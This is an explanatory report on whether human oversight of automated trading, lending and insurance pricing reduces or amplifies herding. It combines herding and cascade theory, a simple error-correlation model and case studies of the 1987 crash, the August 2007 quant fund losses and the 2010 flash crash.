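# Whether human oversight reduces or amplifies herding in automated financial and insurance decisions

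## Herding, human oversight and how to tell whether one affects the other

Herding in finance means copying what others do while setting aside one's own information. Economists have long studied it among fund managers, stock analysts and investors. Banks, insurers and investment firms now leave many decisions to software that trades securities, scores borrowers and proposes premiums. Firms with similar software can act alike without copying each other, so an error that would have stayed small inside one firm appears in all of them at once.

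Human oversight, a person's power to approve, adjust, stop or set limits on an automated decision, is a common response to concerns about herding. It could make firms' decisions more varied, because people pause, disagree with one another and often know things about a client or market that are missing from the data. It could also make decisions more alike, because people panic together, defer to the model's output and step in late. The effect depends on how large the overseers' mistakes are and how closely they correlate with the model's mistakes and with each other's, all of which can in principle be measured.

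### Imitation, common causes and shared models

Bikhchandani and Sharma (2001) give a usable test for herding in *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets*. An investor herds if she would have invested without knowing what others decided, but holds back when she finds that they have stayed out, or the reverse. In the paper's example, 100 investors consider an emerging market, and 20 think it worthwhile while 80 do not. If all 100 pooled their views, they would stay away. But if a few of the 20 decide first, some of the pessimists revise their opinion and follow, and most of the 100 may end up invested.

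An insurance underwriter, who decides which risks to cover and at what premium, might have claims records that point to worsening floods in a river valley. She sees two larger insurers offering cheap cover there, assumes they know something about new flood defences, and cuts her own premium. This is herding, because the other insurers' prices changed her view of the flood risk. If she had cut the premium only to keep her customers, without changing that view, it would have been price competition.

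Common-cause correlation looks like herding from outside, but the similar actions come from shared data, models, rules or incentives, without imitation. Bikhchandani and Sharma call the version with shared information "spurious herding". In their example, a sudden rise in interest rates makes shares less attractive to everybody, so many investors sell. Similarly, if the cost of reinsurance (the cover that insurers buy for themselves) jumped, every home insurer on a coast might raise premiums in the same month without considering what its rivals were doing.

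Model monoculture is the special case in which many firms rely on the same model, or on models that make the same errors. If funds size their positions with the same volatility model and it understates risk, they will all hold too much. Insurers that license the same catastrophe model (software that simulates disasters to estimate possible losses) will all charge too little on the same stretch of coast if the model understates storm surge there.

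Bikhchandani and Sharma describe spurious herding as efficient. That seems right for the interest-rate example, where the shared information is true, but it does not hold for a shared mistake. According to *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026), Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in 2021 that welfare can fall when many decision-makers adopt the same algorithm, even if it beats every alternative available to each of them, because the errors correlate. Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, also distinguish herding from monoculture, and both from collusion, which requires deliberate coordination. They add that herding can be individually sensible and even useful, as when depositors leave an insolvent bank, but can still make prices swing.

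Monoculture can make lenders more likely to wrongly refuse the same applicant without making any of them less accurate. Suppose that three lenders each wrongly refuse one creditworthy applicant in ten. All three will refuse one creditworthy applicant in a thousand if their errors are independent, but one in ten if they use the same model. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) therefore focuses on the probability that all the models fail together rather than on the error of each model.

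Researchers disagree about how much harm algorithmic monoculture causes. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, conclude that the commonly cited objections fail and that the remaining ones have some force but are not decisive against monoculture in general. They write about domains such as hiring, lending and criminal justice, and doubt that monoculture raises the risk of the same people being shut out everywhere. Financial markets pose a further difficulty because each firm's sales move the price other firms face.

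### Cascades

In an information cascade, each person finds it best to follow earlier choices, so those who follow no longer reveal their private information. Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, and Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, developed the idea independently. For example, suppose traders decide one after another whether to buy an asset at a fixed price. The asset is equally likely to be good or bad. Each trader has a private signal that is right 70% of the time and can see earlier traders' choices but not their signals.

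Angela has a good signal and buys. Bob has a bad signal, but he can infer from Angela's purchase that hers was good. The two signals cancel, so he tosses a coin, which comes up "buy". Claire's signal is also bad. She knows that Angela's was good and thinks Bob's probably was too, since a trader in his position always buys with a good signal but only half the time with a bad one. Bayes' rule then gives her a 57% probability that the asset is good, despite her own signal, so she buys. David learns nothing from her purchase, because she would have bought whatever her signal was. He and everyone after him therefore face the same decision she did and also buy, even though two of the first three signals were bad.

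In the model of Bikhchandani and colleagues, if each person's private signal is correct with probability p, the long-run chance of a wrong cascade is (2 − p)(1 − p) / [2(1 − p + p²)]. At p = 0.7 that is about 25%, hardly better than the 30% error rate of a trader who ignores everybody else. A hundred pooled signals of the same quality would almost never point the wrong way, but when traders decide in sequence, most of that information goes unused.

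Cascades are also brittle, because they rest on what the first few people knew, however many have joined since. Even a public announcement weaker than one trader's private signal can break one, and so can a well-informed latecomer who acts on what she knows. Banerjee shows that everyone may gain from a rule that makes some people use only their own information. A reviewer who opens the client's file and acts on what she finds can break a cascade in the same way as the latecomer, but one who first asks what other firms are doing is in Claire's position.

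The sequence above holds the price fixed, which limits how well it applies to trading. Avery and Zemsky showed in 1998, as Bikhchandani and Sharma explain, that if the price rises after each purchase to reflect the information behind it, Bob no longer wants to buy on a bad signal and the cascade never starts. A cascade can still occur when traders are also unsure how well informed the others are. Loan approvals and insurance quotes are probably closer to the fixed-price case, since no market-maker reprices a borrower after each bank's decision.

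### Reputation as a reason to override together

In a cascade, people copy others who may know more. *Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) describes a different motive, which is the wish to look competent. Two managers decide in turn on the same investment, and neither they nor their employers know whether either manager is able. Able managers observe the same informative signal, while the others observe noise. Agreement therefore counts as a sign of ability even when the decision turns out badly, because the failure looks like bad luck that misled two able people. A manager who is wrong alone does not have this excuse, so the second manager does best to copy the first, whatever her own signal.

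Scharfstein and Stein's theory of investment can be extended to overrides, which are human decisions that replace or change what the system would have done. This is an inference that they did not test. A chief risk officer who hears that her rivals have taken their trading systems off automatic has a reason to do the same. If she leaves hers on and it loses money, she alone must explain why, but if she switches it off and that proves wrong, everyone else made the same mistake. Similarly, while nobody else overrides, she has a reason to leave a doubtful output alone. Concern for reputation could therefore produce a long period without overrides, followed by a week in which all firms override their systems.

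Giving overseers at different firms different information would help less than one might hope, because they would still have a motive to herd. Scharfstein and Stein thought that managers in their model would herd only if able managers' errors were correlated. *Herd Behavior and Investment: Comment* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2000) showed that in the same model the second manager can herd even when the signals are independent, except in a knife-edge case. With symmetric signals, that case is the one in which good and bad investments are exactly equally likely beforehand. Devenow and Welch (1996) describe managers who "hide in the herd" so that nobody can evaluate them, and pay that depends on performance against a benchmark gives managers a further reason to stay close to it.

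### What an overseer actually does

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy authority for EU institutions, gives a working definition of oversight in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). It means the active involvement of at least one person who monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. In finance, that covers different jobs. A loan officer may approve each mortgage before the bank makes an offer. A trader may watch an algorithm that runs by itself, with the power to stop it. A board may decide in January how far a pricing system can move premiums during the year, and then leave it alone.

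Approving each decision gives a person the most chances to use local knowledge, but also the most chances to approve outputs without scrutiny. EDPS cites a study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system, and their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestions were wrong. This is automation bias, the tendency to accept an output because a machine produced it. The study shows that experienced professionals can adopt a system's errors, but because it comes from medicine, it is weak evidence of how strong the effect is in a bank.

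A human monitor with a stop button lets the software run on ordinary days and intervenes on bad ones, when monitors at every firm are watching the same price fall. Limits set in advance avoid that problem because people choose them in calm conditions, but they then operate as automatic rules. If many boards choose the same loss limit, their systems will sell at the same level of loss.

Kohli's *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (2026) gives this last point some support. In his simulated market of investors advised by AI agents, market-wide selling came from automated rules such as volatility targets and loss limits. The agents' shared opinions contributed hardly anything to it and mostly moved money from one share to another. Spreading clients over more model providers changed his measure of the worst price falls by 0.2%. That measure fell by 63% when he varied the settings of the risk rules,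 staged the trades and added a brake on participation. The paper is a preprint by an independent researcher who built the simulated market himself, so the figures matter less than the mechanism.

Friction is distinct from judgement. It is anything that delays or staggers action, such as an approval step, a review date or a trading halt. An approver who never changes a decision still spreads a hundred sales over an afternoon, but a timer might do that equally well. Delay can also make a correction arrive after the need for it has passed, as insurance price cycles suggest.

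### Counting independent decisions

If N firms make decisions whose errors have equal variance and a correlation of ρ between any two firms, the group behaves like a smaller number of unrelated decision-makers. That effective number of independent decisions is

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

It is the number of unrelated decision-makers whose average decision would have the same variance as the group's.

| Firms (N) | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.77 |
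|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9.9 | 3.3 | 1.3 |

Adding firms soon stops helping, because the effective number of independent firms can never exceed 1/ρ. The nonzero correlations in the table come from *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026), which tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 settled yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. All three models have since been superseded. Their errors had a mean correlation of 0.77, compared with the range of 0.1 to 0.3 that Spiro cites for human forecasters. At a correlation of 0.77, three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones.

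However, the gap between people and machines may be smaller than it looks. Spiro measures error as the forecast minus the outcome, so a surprising outcome pushes every forecaster's error in the same direction. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any particular bias. The human range also comes from a different study.

Kohli applies the formula to AI investment advice, assuming that one provider has about 80% of chatbot use and that 40% of the variation in advice reflects the individual client. Under these assumptions, the clients' views are equivalent to those of about 2.0 independent investors, however many clients there are. The number rises to 2.7 with the more even provider shares found among business customers. Spreading clients evenly across providers would raise it only to 3.5, because different models give partly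 similar advice.

### A simple model of oversight

The model in this part is the reference's own illustration and not a published result. Many firms use one automated model, whose error m has variance 1. At each firm an overseer has a say, with weight w, and makes an error h_i. The firm's error is

(1 − w)m + w·h_i.

Three numbers describe the overseers: the standard deviation s of their errors, the correlation c of those errors with the model's error, and the correlation r between one overseer's error and another's. In the average over many firms, whatever is peculiar to each overseer cancels out and only the part that they have in common remains. The variance of the average error is then

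(1 − w)² + 2w(1 − w)cs + w²rs².

The first term is the part of the model's error that remains. The second measures how much overseers repeat that error, and the third measures how much their own errors coincide. With overseers anchored on the model (c = 0.8, r = 0.7, s = 1) and w = 0.5, the terms are 0.25, 0.4 and 0.175, which sum to 0.825. The table compares this case with two others and also gives the variance of a single firm's error and the correlation between firms.

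| Case, at w = 0.5 unless stated | One firm's error variance | Variance of the average | Correlation between firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| No oversight (w = 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Independent overseers (c = r = 0, s = 1) | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Anchored overseers (c = 0.8, r = 0.7, s = 1) | 0.9 | 0.825 | 0.92 |
| Strong shared reactions (c = 0.5, r = 0.9, s = 2) | 1.75 | 1.65 | 0.94 |

Independent overseers remove three quarters of the market-wide error variance. Anchored overseers remove less than a fifth, although they carry half the weight in every decision. Overseers with strong shared reactions add 65% to the variance. In this last row, the correlation between firms falls slightly, from 1 to 0.94, even though the error of the whole market grows. Judged by correlation alone, this oversight would look like a modest success, so the size of the errors must also be measured.

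When w is small, the variance is roughly 1 − 2w(1 − cs), so a little oversight reduces it only if cs is below 1. The product cs is the error that overseers make on average, in the same direction, when the model is off by one unit. If overseers exaggerate the model's mistake, so that cs is above 1, any amount of oversight increases the variance under these assumptions. In the case of strong shared reactions, cs is exactly 1 and the variance is 1 + 2.6w², which rises as soon as w is above zero.

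Even when cs is below 1, some values of w can raise the variance. Suppose the overseers' errors are unrelated to the model's but closely correlated with each other because the overseers share a mood (c = 0, r = 0.9, s = 2). The variance falls to about 0.85 at w = 0.1 but rises to 1.15 at w = 0.5.

The model assumes that prices do not respond to the firms' decisions, that nobody acts late, and that human judgement carries the same weight in calm and in crisis. The last assumption is probably the least realistic, because people intervene more in a crash, when they are all reacting to the same news. A firm's overseers might therefore look independent for years and then fall in the bottom row during a crash.

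### Evidence that would settle a case

The first step is to compare decisions made with and without oversight. The easiest way is to log what the system proposed before any human review, alongside what the firm finally did. With such logs from several firms, and the eventual outcomes, one could estimate c, r and s directly. The logs would still not show how the market would have behaved without overseers, because prices would have moved differently if every firm had followed its system. Studying that would call for some markets to adopt oversight earlier than others, ideally chosen at random.

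Before-and-after comparisons can mislead. Spiro also tested whether human forecasters had absorbed the models' errors after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Their forecasts on 179 open questions shifted towards what the models would later predict, with a correlation of 0.20. But both were also moving towards the truth, and once he allowed for that, the models' separate influence was too small to distinguish from zero. His test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size he estimated, so it does not rule out such an influence.

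The comparison also has to span firms, because a firm's own records can't show whether its overseers' errors are correlated with those of overseers elsewhere. If overseers have half the weight in each decision, and their errors are as large as the model's but uncorrelated with them, every firm finds that oversight has cut its error variance from 1 to 0.5. But the variance of the average error across firms is 0.25 if the overseers are independent of each other, and 0.475 if their errors correlate at 0.9.

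Finding the reason for the correlation is harder still. Bikhchandani and Sharma doubt that data on holdings and prices can ever separate the motives for herding, though controlling for public news can remove some of the common causes. The right remedy depends on the reason. Hiding other firms' overrides until each overseer has decided would weaken imitation, but it would not reduce correlation caused by a news feed that they all read. Records of timing would help most, because an overseer who wrote down her override before she could have known of anyone else's did not copy it.

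## October 1987 and August 2007: fund managers and their trading formulas

The stock market crash of October 1987 allows an unusually direct comparison between what a trading formula required and what people did. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell 31% from the close on Tuesday 13 October to the close on Monday 19 October. It fell 22.6% on the Monday alone. President Reagan appointed the Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), usually called the Brady Commission after its chairman, Nicholas Brady, to investigate. Its staff collected transaction records from the exchanges and estimated how much investors known as portfolio insurers should have sold under their formulas and how much they actually sold.

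### How portfolio insurance works

Portfolio insurance is a trading rule, not an insurance policy. The investor moves money out of shares as prices fall and back into them as prices rise, so that the fund gains when the market rises but should never fall below a chosen value. The firms that sold the strategy, mostly to pension funds, used models based on options theory to calculate the mix of shares and cash.

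A simpler rule, which behaves in much the same way, is to hold shares worth four times the amount by which the fund exceeds its floor. Suppose a fund has $100 million and a floor of $80 million. It starts with $80 million in shares, and the market then falls 10% twice.

| $ million | Shares before trading | Cash before trading | Whole fund | Shares allowed by the rule | Sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
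| Start | 80 | 20 | 100 | 80 | 0 |
| After a 10% fall | 72 | 20 | 92 | 48 | 24 |
| After another 10% fall | 43.2 | 44 | 87.2 | 28.8 | 14.4 |

The first sale is about a quarter of the fund. That is close to the typical model the Task Force described, under which a fund would sell more than 20% of its portfolio after a 10% fall. The rule does not depend on the reason for the fall or the price the shares will fetch.

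Most portfolio insurers sold index futures instead of shares. Index futures are contracts whose value follows a share index, and they are quicker and cheaper to trade than the shares themselves. Selling them still pushed down share prices, because index arbitrageurs bought the now cheaper futures and sold the underlying shares.

People decided when to run the model, and traders placed the resulting orders. Some firms recalculated the mix throughout the day, while others waited until after the close to avoid trading on swings that might reverse by evening. The delay saved money in a choppy market but lost money in a steady fall. The largest firm in the business was Leland O'Brien Rubinstein, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Leland O'Brien's Image Marred in 'Meltdown'* (1987). Financial History (2018) describes its trader on the Monday of the crash with a telephone receiver in each hand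 and one of the firm's founders hovering beside him.

### Twelve billion dollars called for, less than four billion sold

The decline began on Wednesday 14 October, after news of a larger-than-expected trade deficit and a bill to remove tax benefits from corporate takeovers. By Friday's close the market was down about 10%. The Task Force estimated that the formulas required at least $12 billion of sales by then, and that the insurers had sold less than $4 billion.

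The $12 billion is a rule-of-thumb estimate, not a count of the sales each model's formula produced. The Task Force estimated that $60 billion to $90 billion of shares were under portfolio insurance and took 20% of the lower figure. The upper figure would give $18 billion. The figure for actual sales has a firmer basis. The Task Force's tables show that portfolio insurers sold $3.6 billion of futures from Wednesday to Friday and $0.8 billion of shares on Thursday and Friday, a total of $4.4 billion, or $3.7 billion after subtracting their purchases. The tables omit smaller accounts and Wednesday's share trades, so the true total may be slightly higher, but the insurers had done only about a third of the estimated $12 billion of selling.

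Some of the gap came from the timetable, not from managers who hesitated. If every firm had run its model one day late, the portfolio insurers would by Friday evening have sold only in response to the fall up to Thursday's close, which was 58% of the three-day decline. By the Task Force's rule of thumb, that would have meant about $7 billion of sales. Actual sales were at least $3 billion lower. The Task Force does not say how much of this remaining shortfall came from managers who doubted the formula, hoped for a rebound or could not find buyers at an acceptable price.

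One client had followed its adviser's instructions exactly from Wednesday to Friday. Over the weekend, the adviser still told it to sell 70% of its remaining shares on Monday. The Task Force calls this an extreme example, but it shows that there would have been sell orders on Monday even if all clients had fully followed their advisers' instructions the week before.

### Did the delay soften Friday or worsen Monday?

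The delay almost certainly made Friday's decline smaller. Portfolio insurers sold $2.1 billion of futures that day, 17% of all futures sales by traders other than market makers. Clearing their backlog of at least $8 billion before the close would have required them to sell nearly five times as much. As a group they sold less in the early afternoon, but the Dow still fell 70 points between noon and two o'clock because others were selling.

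The harm came on Monday, when the insurers sold about $5.8 billion of futures and shares, less than the backlog they had started the day with. If they had cleared the backlog on Friday and prices had then held steady, they would have had no reason to sell on Monday. But clearing it would have pushed Friday's prices lower and increased the sales required by the rule. For example, if the rule requires $12 billion of sales for a 10% fall, it requires $1.2 billion for each 1%. If each billion dollars of selling lowers the market by 0.4%, an initial 1% fall leads to sales that lower it by another 0.48%, which lead to further sales, and the total fall is about 1.9%. If each billion lowers the market by roughly 0.83%, every round of sales causes a fall as large as the one before, and the selling continues indefinitely.

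Slower selling helps in this calculation only if new buyers arrive during the pause, and there is some evidence that they can. Kyle and Obizhaeva (2023) compared five crashes and found that prices fell less in 1929 than their model predicted from the quantities sold. They suggest that slower selling steadied the market, but they also point to looser links between markets in 1929, so the case does not isolate the effect of speed.

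Over the weekend of 17 and 18 October 1987, the pause seems to have attracted sellers instead. Investors widely believed that the portfolio insurers were behind on their selling, and the Task Force concluded that aggressive trading firms sold ahead of them, planning to buy back at lower prices. Some American mutual fund managers sold in London on Monday morning to get out before New York opened.

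It is harder to establish how much of Monday's fall came from this anticipation. Across shares and futures, the Task Force's own tables show the trading firms as net sellers of about $0.1 billion on Friday and net buyers of about $1.5 billion on Monday. These figures don't refute the account, since a firm that sells in the morning and buys back in the afternoon can end the day as a net buyer. But the evidence for it comes from interviews and the timing of trades within the day, not from the firms' daily totals.

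Some of the selling also came from outside the formulas. One mutual fund group, facing customer withdrawals, sold about $500 million of shares in Monday's first half hour, a quarter of the volume on the New York Stock Exchange. London was already down 10% by midday there, before New York opened, although a storm had closed the London market on Friday and traders had yet to respond to that day's news.

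Human discretion also added to the selling by index arbitrageurs, who normally sell shares and buy futures at the same moment. On Monday morning the futures appeared extraordinarily cheap, partly because the share index still used Friday's prices for shares that had not yet opened. The arbitrageurs knew this but expected the market to fall much further, so many sold their shares and waited to buy futures. Once most shares had opened, the apparent gap vanished and the arbitrageurs rushed to buy futures together, which produced an hour-long rally.

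The record shows one decision to stop selling. A portfolio insurance client that had sold 13 baskets of shares, each worth almost $100 million, stopped at about two o'clock on Monday. The Dow briefly recovered to 2,000, but the rally cannot be credited to the client alone, because many index arbitrageurs withdrew at about the same time when the exchange's order system became unreliable. Without the arbitrageurs' purchases, futures fell far below the price of the shares, which scared off potential share buyers. The Dow then lost almost 300 points in the last hour and a quarter.

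Over the whole episode, portfolio insurers sold much less than their formulas required. The Task Force estimated the required sales at $20 billion to $30 billion, but its tables show net sales of about $11 billion through Tuesday's close. Human execution therefore seems to have reduced total sales but delayed a large part of them until a day when everyone expected them. Its effect on the market's lowest point is unknown, because the formulas would have required different sales if prices had moved differently.

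Waiting also put the client's money at risk. In the earlier example, a manager who failed to make the first $24 million sale before a further 22.6% fall would have been left with $75.7 million, which was below the floor, instead of $81.2 million. Rubinstein (1988), in *Portfolio Insurance and the Market Crash*, reports that most programmes stayed above their minimum, although many did worse than expected. As a founder of Leland O'Brien Rubinstein, he had an interest in the answer. He thought that the size of the hedge already in place mattered more than the amount of trading during the crash, and that cautious programmes probably did best. On that view, the most useful human decision was how much risk to carry, which was made weeks earlier.

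On Tuesday companies announced plans to buy back their own shares, worth more than $6 billion by the evening, and the Task Force credits them with turning the market that afternoon. Their directors were considering the value of their own businesses, which neither the falling index nor the insurers' formulas took into account. Futures trading in Chicago also stopped for 50 minutes around midday, which shut out most of the insurers. The Dow rose by 125 points within 45 minutes, then lost almost 100 soon after futures trading resumed. The stoppage was an early test of the coordinated trading halts that the Task Force recommended.

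### Why unannounced selling moves prices so much

The insured shares were worth only about 2% of the American stock market, and ordinary models of trading could not explain how sales from such a small group caused such a large fall. Gennotte and Leland (1990), in *Market Liquidity, Hedging, and Crashes*, argue that these models left out what other investors learn from prices.

Most investors cannot see why somebody is selling, so a lower price could mean that the shares are a bargain or that better-informed people have bad news. A portfolio insurer's sale reflects no news, because the formula responds only to the earlier fall in price. Investors who knew this would be glad to buy, but those who did not might take the lower price as a bad sign and hold back or sell too, which would lower the price further and trigger more formula selling. In Gennotte and Leland's model, a small change can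 then make the price drop suddenly to a much lower level, even when relatively few investors follow the formula.

In this account, the portfolio insurers sold together because they had similar rules, which is common-cause correlation. The investors who drew a false conclusion from those sales were more like traders in an information cascade. So people could turn a modest amount of automatic selling into a crash without panicking or making a logical error.

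*Crash Showed Danger of Insured Assets*, a critical article on portfolio insurance, reports that in the model, insured assets equal to 5% of the market can set off a 30% fall if nobody knows about the planned sales. It also cites the economist Merton Miller, who thought that announcing the sales in advance might have brought in buyers sooner. The 5% figure is at least twice the real share of insured assets in 1987, so the example is better read as a demonstration than as an estimate. Leland co-founded the leading portfolio insurance firm, and his product looks better if the crash was caused by secrecy than if it was caused by the selling itself.

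This theory appears to conflict with the evidence that the insurers' backlog was widely known, but a rumour of heavy selling is different from an announcement of who will sell how much, and when. The rumour gave trading firms a reason to sell first, while a pension fund still could not tell which of Monday's orders came from a formula. With the details, the fund could have prepared to buy. Partial knowledge may therefore have been worse than either full disclosure or none, although nobody has tested this on the 1987 data with the insurers' actual instructions.

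### August 2007: when funds reduced their borrowing

Twenty years later, a group of long-short quantitative equity funds ran into similar trouble. These funds use models to rank shares. They buy the shares they expect to do well, the long side, and borrow and sell those they expect to do badly, the short side. When the two sides are equal in size, the effects of a rise or fall in the whole market roughly cancel out. The profit on each dollar is small, so the funds borrow money to hold large positions.

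A fund might have $100 million of capital, $400 million of long positions and $400 million of short positions. Another fund with similar holdings closes its own positions, selling the shares it owns and buying back the ones it has shorted. As a result, the first fund's long positions fall 1% and the shares it has shorted rise 1%. It loses $8 million, or 8% of its capital, though the overall market may not have moved. If its lenders allow no more than $8 of positions for each dollar of capital, it must now close $64 million of positions. Those trades go in the same direction as the other fund's and cause losses at the next fund with similar holdings. This is deleveraging, which means closing positions to reduce borrowing or risk. It works much like the portfolio insurers' formula, because a loss leads to trades that cause more losses.

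Nobody outside the funds could see their positions, so *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2007) used a simulated fund instead. It bought shares that had done worse than average the previous day and shorted those that had done better, in proportion to the difference. If the average share had risen 1%, one that had risen 3% became a short position and one that had fallen 1% became an equally large long position. The strategy bets that the previous day's moves will partly reverse. Economists had described this simple strategy years earlier, so it could not have been designed to fit the crisis.

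| Simulated return | 7 August | 8 August | 9 August | 10 August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per dollar of long positions | −1.16% | −2.83% | −2.86% | +5.92% |
| On capital, with $4 long and $4 short per dollar | −4.6% | −11.3% | −11.4% | +23.7% |

The three losses add up to 6.85% before borrowing, about 12 times the strategy's normal daily variation. Most of the money came back on Friday. Real funds had a similar week. Khandani and Lo note that some of the most successful equity hedge funds reported record losses from 6 to 9 August, with the losses concentrated among quantitative funds. Portfolios that traded on different time scales and were normally uncorrelated moved together, with correlations above 0.8. At a correlation of 0.8, ten portfolios provide about as much diversification as 1.2 independent ones.

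Khandani and Lo infer from the speed of the losses and their effect on prices that at least one large fund had to close its positions in a hurry. They suggest that this was a fund with several strategies or a bank's own trading desk, which may have faced a demand for more collateral or decided to cut risk after losses elsewhere. The rebound supports their inference, since prices that fall because of bad news about companies would not be expected to recover two days later. But it doesn't identify the seller or show that there was only one. According to CXO Advisory's summary of the paper, Khandani and Lo called the evidence largely circumstantial.

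Their follow-up, *Evidence from Factors and Transactions Data*, uses records of trades to examine the events more closely. Khandani and Lo identify one burst of selling on 1 August, from 10:45 to 11:30 a.m., and another on 6 August, from the opening until 1 p.m. They also simulate a fast market-making strategy, which earns money by trading with people who want to buy or sell immediately. The strategy lost money in the week of 6 August but made money before and after. They conclude that market makers suddenly withdrew capital starting on 8 August, just when the funds needed trading partners. Khandani and Lo inferred these dates from patterns in prices and trades, and no fund's own records confirm them.

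### What the models traded and what people decided

A system like Khandani and Lo's simulated fund would have kept buying shares that others were dumping, because it bought the shares that had done worst the day before. The simulated fund lost money this way, but its purchases would have slowed the fall in prices. Decisions to shrink or stop such systems probably made the fall worse. Those decisions came from lenders asking for collateral, risk officers enforcing limits and managers who no longer trusted their models, though some of the limits may have been automatic. The public evidence is not enough to tell a lender's demand from a manager's choice, and only the manager's choice would count as an override.

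The best-known manager to step in was Jim Simons, the founder of Renaissance Technologies. According to Gregory Zuckerman's history of the firm, *The Man Who Solved the Market* (2019), Simons overruled colleagues who wanted to let the trading system run, and he had positions in the firm's Medallion fund cut. The losses ended soon afterwards. Some employees complained that the cuts had cost the fund a lot of profit, but Simons said he would make the same decision again.

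Both sides had a case, because nobody knew on Thursday night whether Friday would bring a recovery or another loss. In the simulated returns, a fund that began with $100 and held $8 of positions per dollar of capital had about $75 after three days. If it kept the same ratio on Friday, it recovered to $93. If the manager halved the ratio on Thursday night, it recovered only to $84. But if Friday had brought another loss like Thursday's, the fund that kept its ratio would have dropped to $66 and the one that halved it to $71, and lenders might have closed the weaker fund.

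The balance is different for the market as a whole, because each manager who cut positions reduced the danger to one fund but moved prices against all the funds with similar holdings. Many managers could each make a sensible decision and together cause the loss they feared. This was herding only where managers cut because others were cutting, and common-cause correlation if each had simply hit a loss limit. Zuckerman's account describes how one unusually successful firm argued about the choice, but it relies on the memories of people who knew the outcome, and it doesn't show how many other managers did the same.

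On 13 August, Goldman Sachs announced that it and outside investors would put $3 billion into its Global Equity Opportunities fund, which had lost around 30% of its value. New capital lowers a fund's ratio of positions to capital without any sales, so it protects the fund without hurting others that hold similar positions. The announcement came after Friday's rebound, so it cannot have caused it. Few funds have a parent that can find billions of dollars in a weekend, and most had to choose between holding their positions and selling.

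In 1987 the formulas called for selling and people held some of it back, whereas in 2007 people or their lenders forced the selling, though the models, as far as one can tell, would mostly have kept trading. In both cases, delay helped the market only if somebody was ready to buy while the sellers waited. Kohli likens automated investment advice to both episodes, and the same condition would apply if people delayed trades based on that advice.

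Quantitative equity funds lost money again in June and July 2025, over several weeks rather than in a three-day collapse like that of August 2007, but these losses can't yet serve as a third case. Brokers' estimates and press reports give a fair idea of the returns, but they don't show what the systems proposed, which positions managers cut by hand or when lenders intervened. There seems to be no reconstruction of that summer's losses, or of any in 2026, as detailed as Khandani and Lo's. Comparing a fund's log of proposed trades with the trades it made would be more useful than another estimate of its returns.

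## May 2010 and later trading halts: pausing the machines so that people can decide

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and mostly recovered within about half an hour, in what became known as the flash crash. The recovery began after a futures exchange automatically stopped trading for five seconds and buyers came back. In the same minutes, many trading firms' systems shut down automatically so that staff could decide whether to continue, and so many firms stayed out that some shares traded for a penny. Comparing the two kinds of pause gives some idea of what makes a pause helpful.

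### An order with no price limit and a five-second pause

Staff at two American regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructed the day in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). Investors were already nervous about Greek government debt when, at 2:32 p.m. in New York, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect shares it owned against a fall in price. The E-mini is a future on the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large American companies.

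The company used an algorithm with a target of selling 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or how fast the order went through. If traders exchanged 20,000 contracts in one minute, the target for the next was 1,800, and if volume rose to 50,000, the target rose to 4,500. High volume usually means that there are plenty of buyers, but it can also mean that traders are passing the same contracts back and forth. The algorithm had no way to distinguish between these cases, and neither did the portfolio insurers' formulas of 1987.

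In a similar sale within the previous year, the same company had combined manual trading with several algorithms that took account of price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell. On 6 May the whole order took about 20 minutes. A person chose the faster setting, so human control over this order mostly ended before the crash began.

| New York time | Trading in the E-mini |
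|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | The algorithm starts to sell. Fast trading firms, arbitrageurs and longer-term investors buy. |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | The fast firms sell about 2,000 of the contracts they have just bought, and the price falls about 3%. |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | The fast firms trade more than 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their holdings. The price falls another 1.7%. |
| 2:45:28 | The exchange stops trading. |
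| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes. The price steadies and then starts to rise. |
| About 2:51 | The algorithm finishes the order. |
| 3:08 | The price is almost back to its level before the drop. |

Just before the pause, buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained, less than 1% of the number that morning. The exchange's software had detected that the next trades would set off a chain of stop orders, which are instructions to sell once the price falls to a chosen level. The software halts trading if such a chain would move the E-mini by more than six index points, about 0.6% at the time. For five seconds, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades took place. Trading then resumed with an auction like the one that starts each day.

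An auction can steady a market even if nobody changes their mind about what shares are worth. In ordinary trading, a large sale uses up the buy orders waiting at that instant, even if more buyers would arrive two seconds later. The auction collects orders over the five seconds and sets one price for them.

The CFTC and SEC staff concluded that a pause can give people time to reconsider and algorithms time to reset. The E-mini's recovery is much better evidence that algorithms reset than that people reconsidered, because the pause lasted five seconds, which is hardly enough time for a trader to read a headline or consult a risk manager.

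The algorithm had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45, so it sold the remaining 40,000 or so after the pause, mostly while the price was rising. Most of the recovery must therefore have come from buyers returning. But we can't tell from a single pause what would have happened without it, and the price may have been low enough by then to attract buyers anyway.

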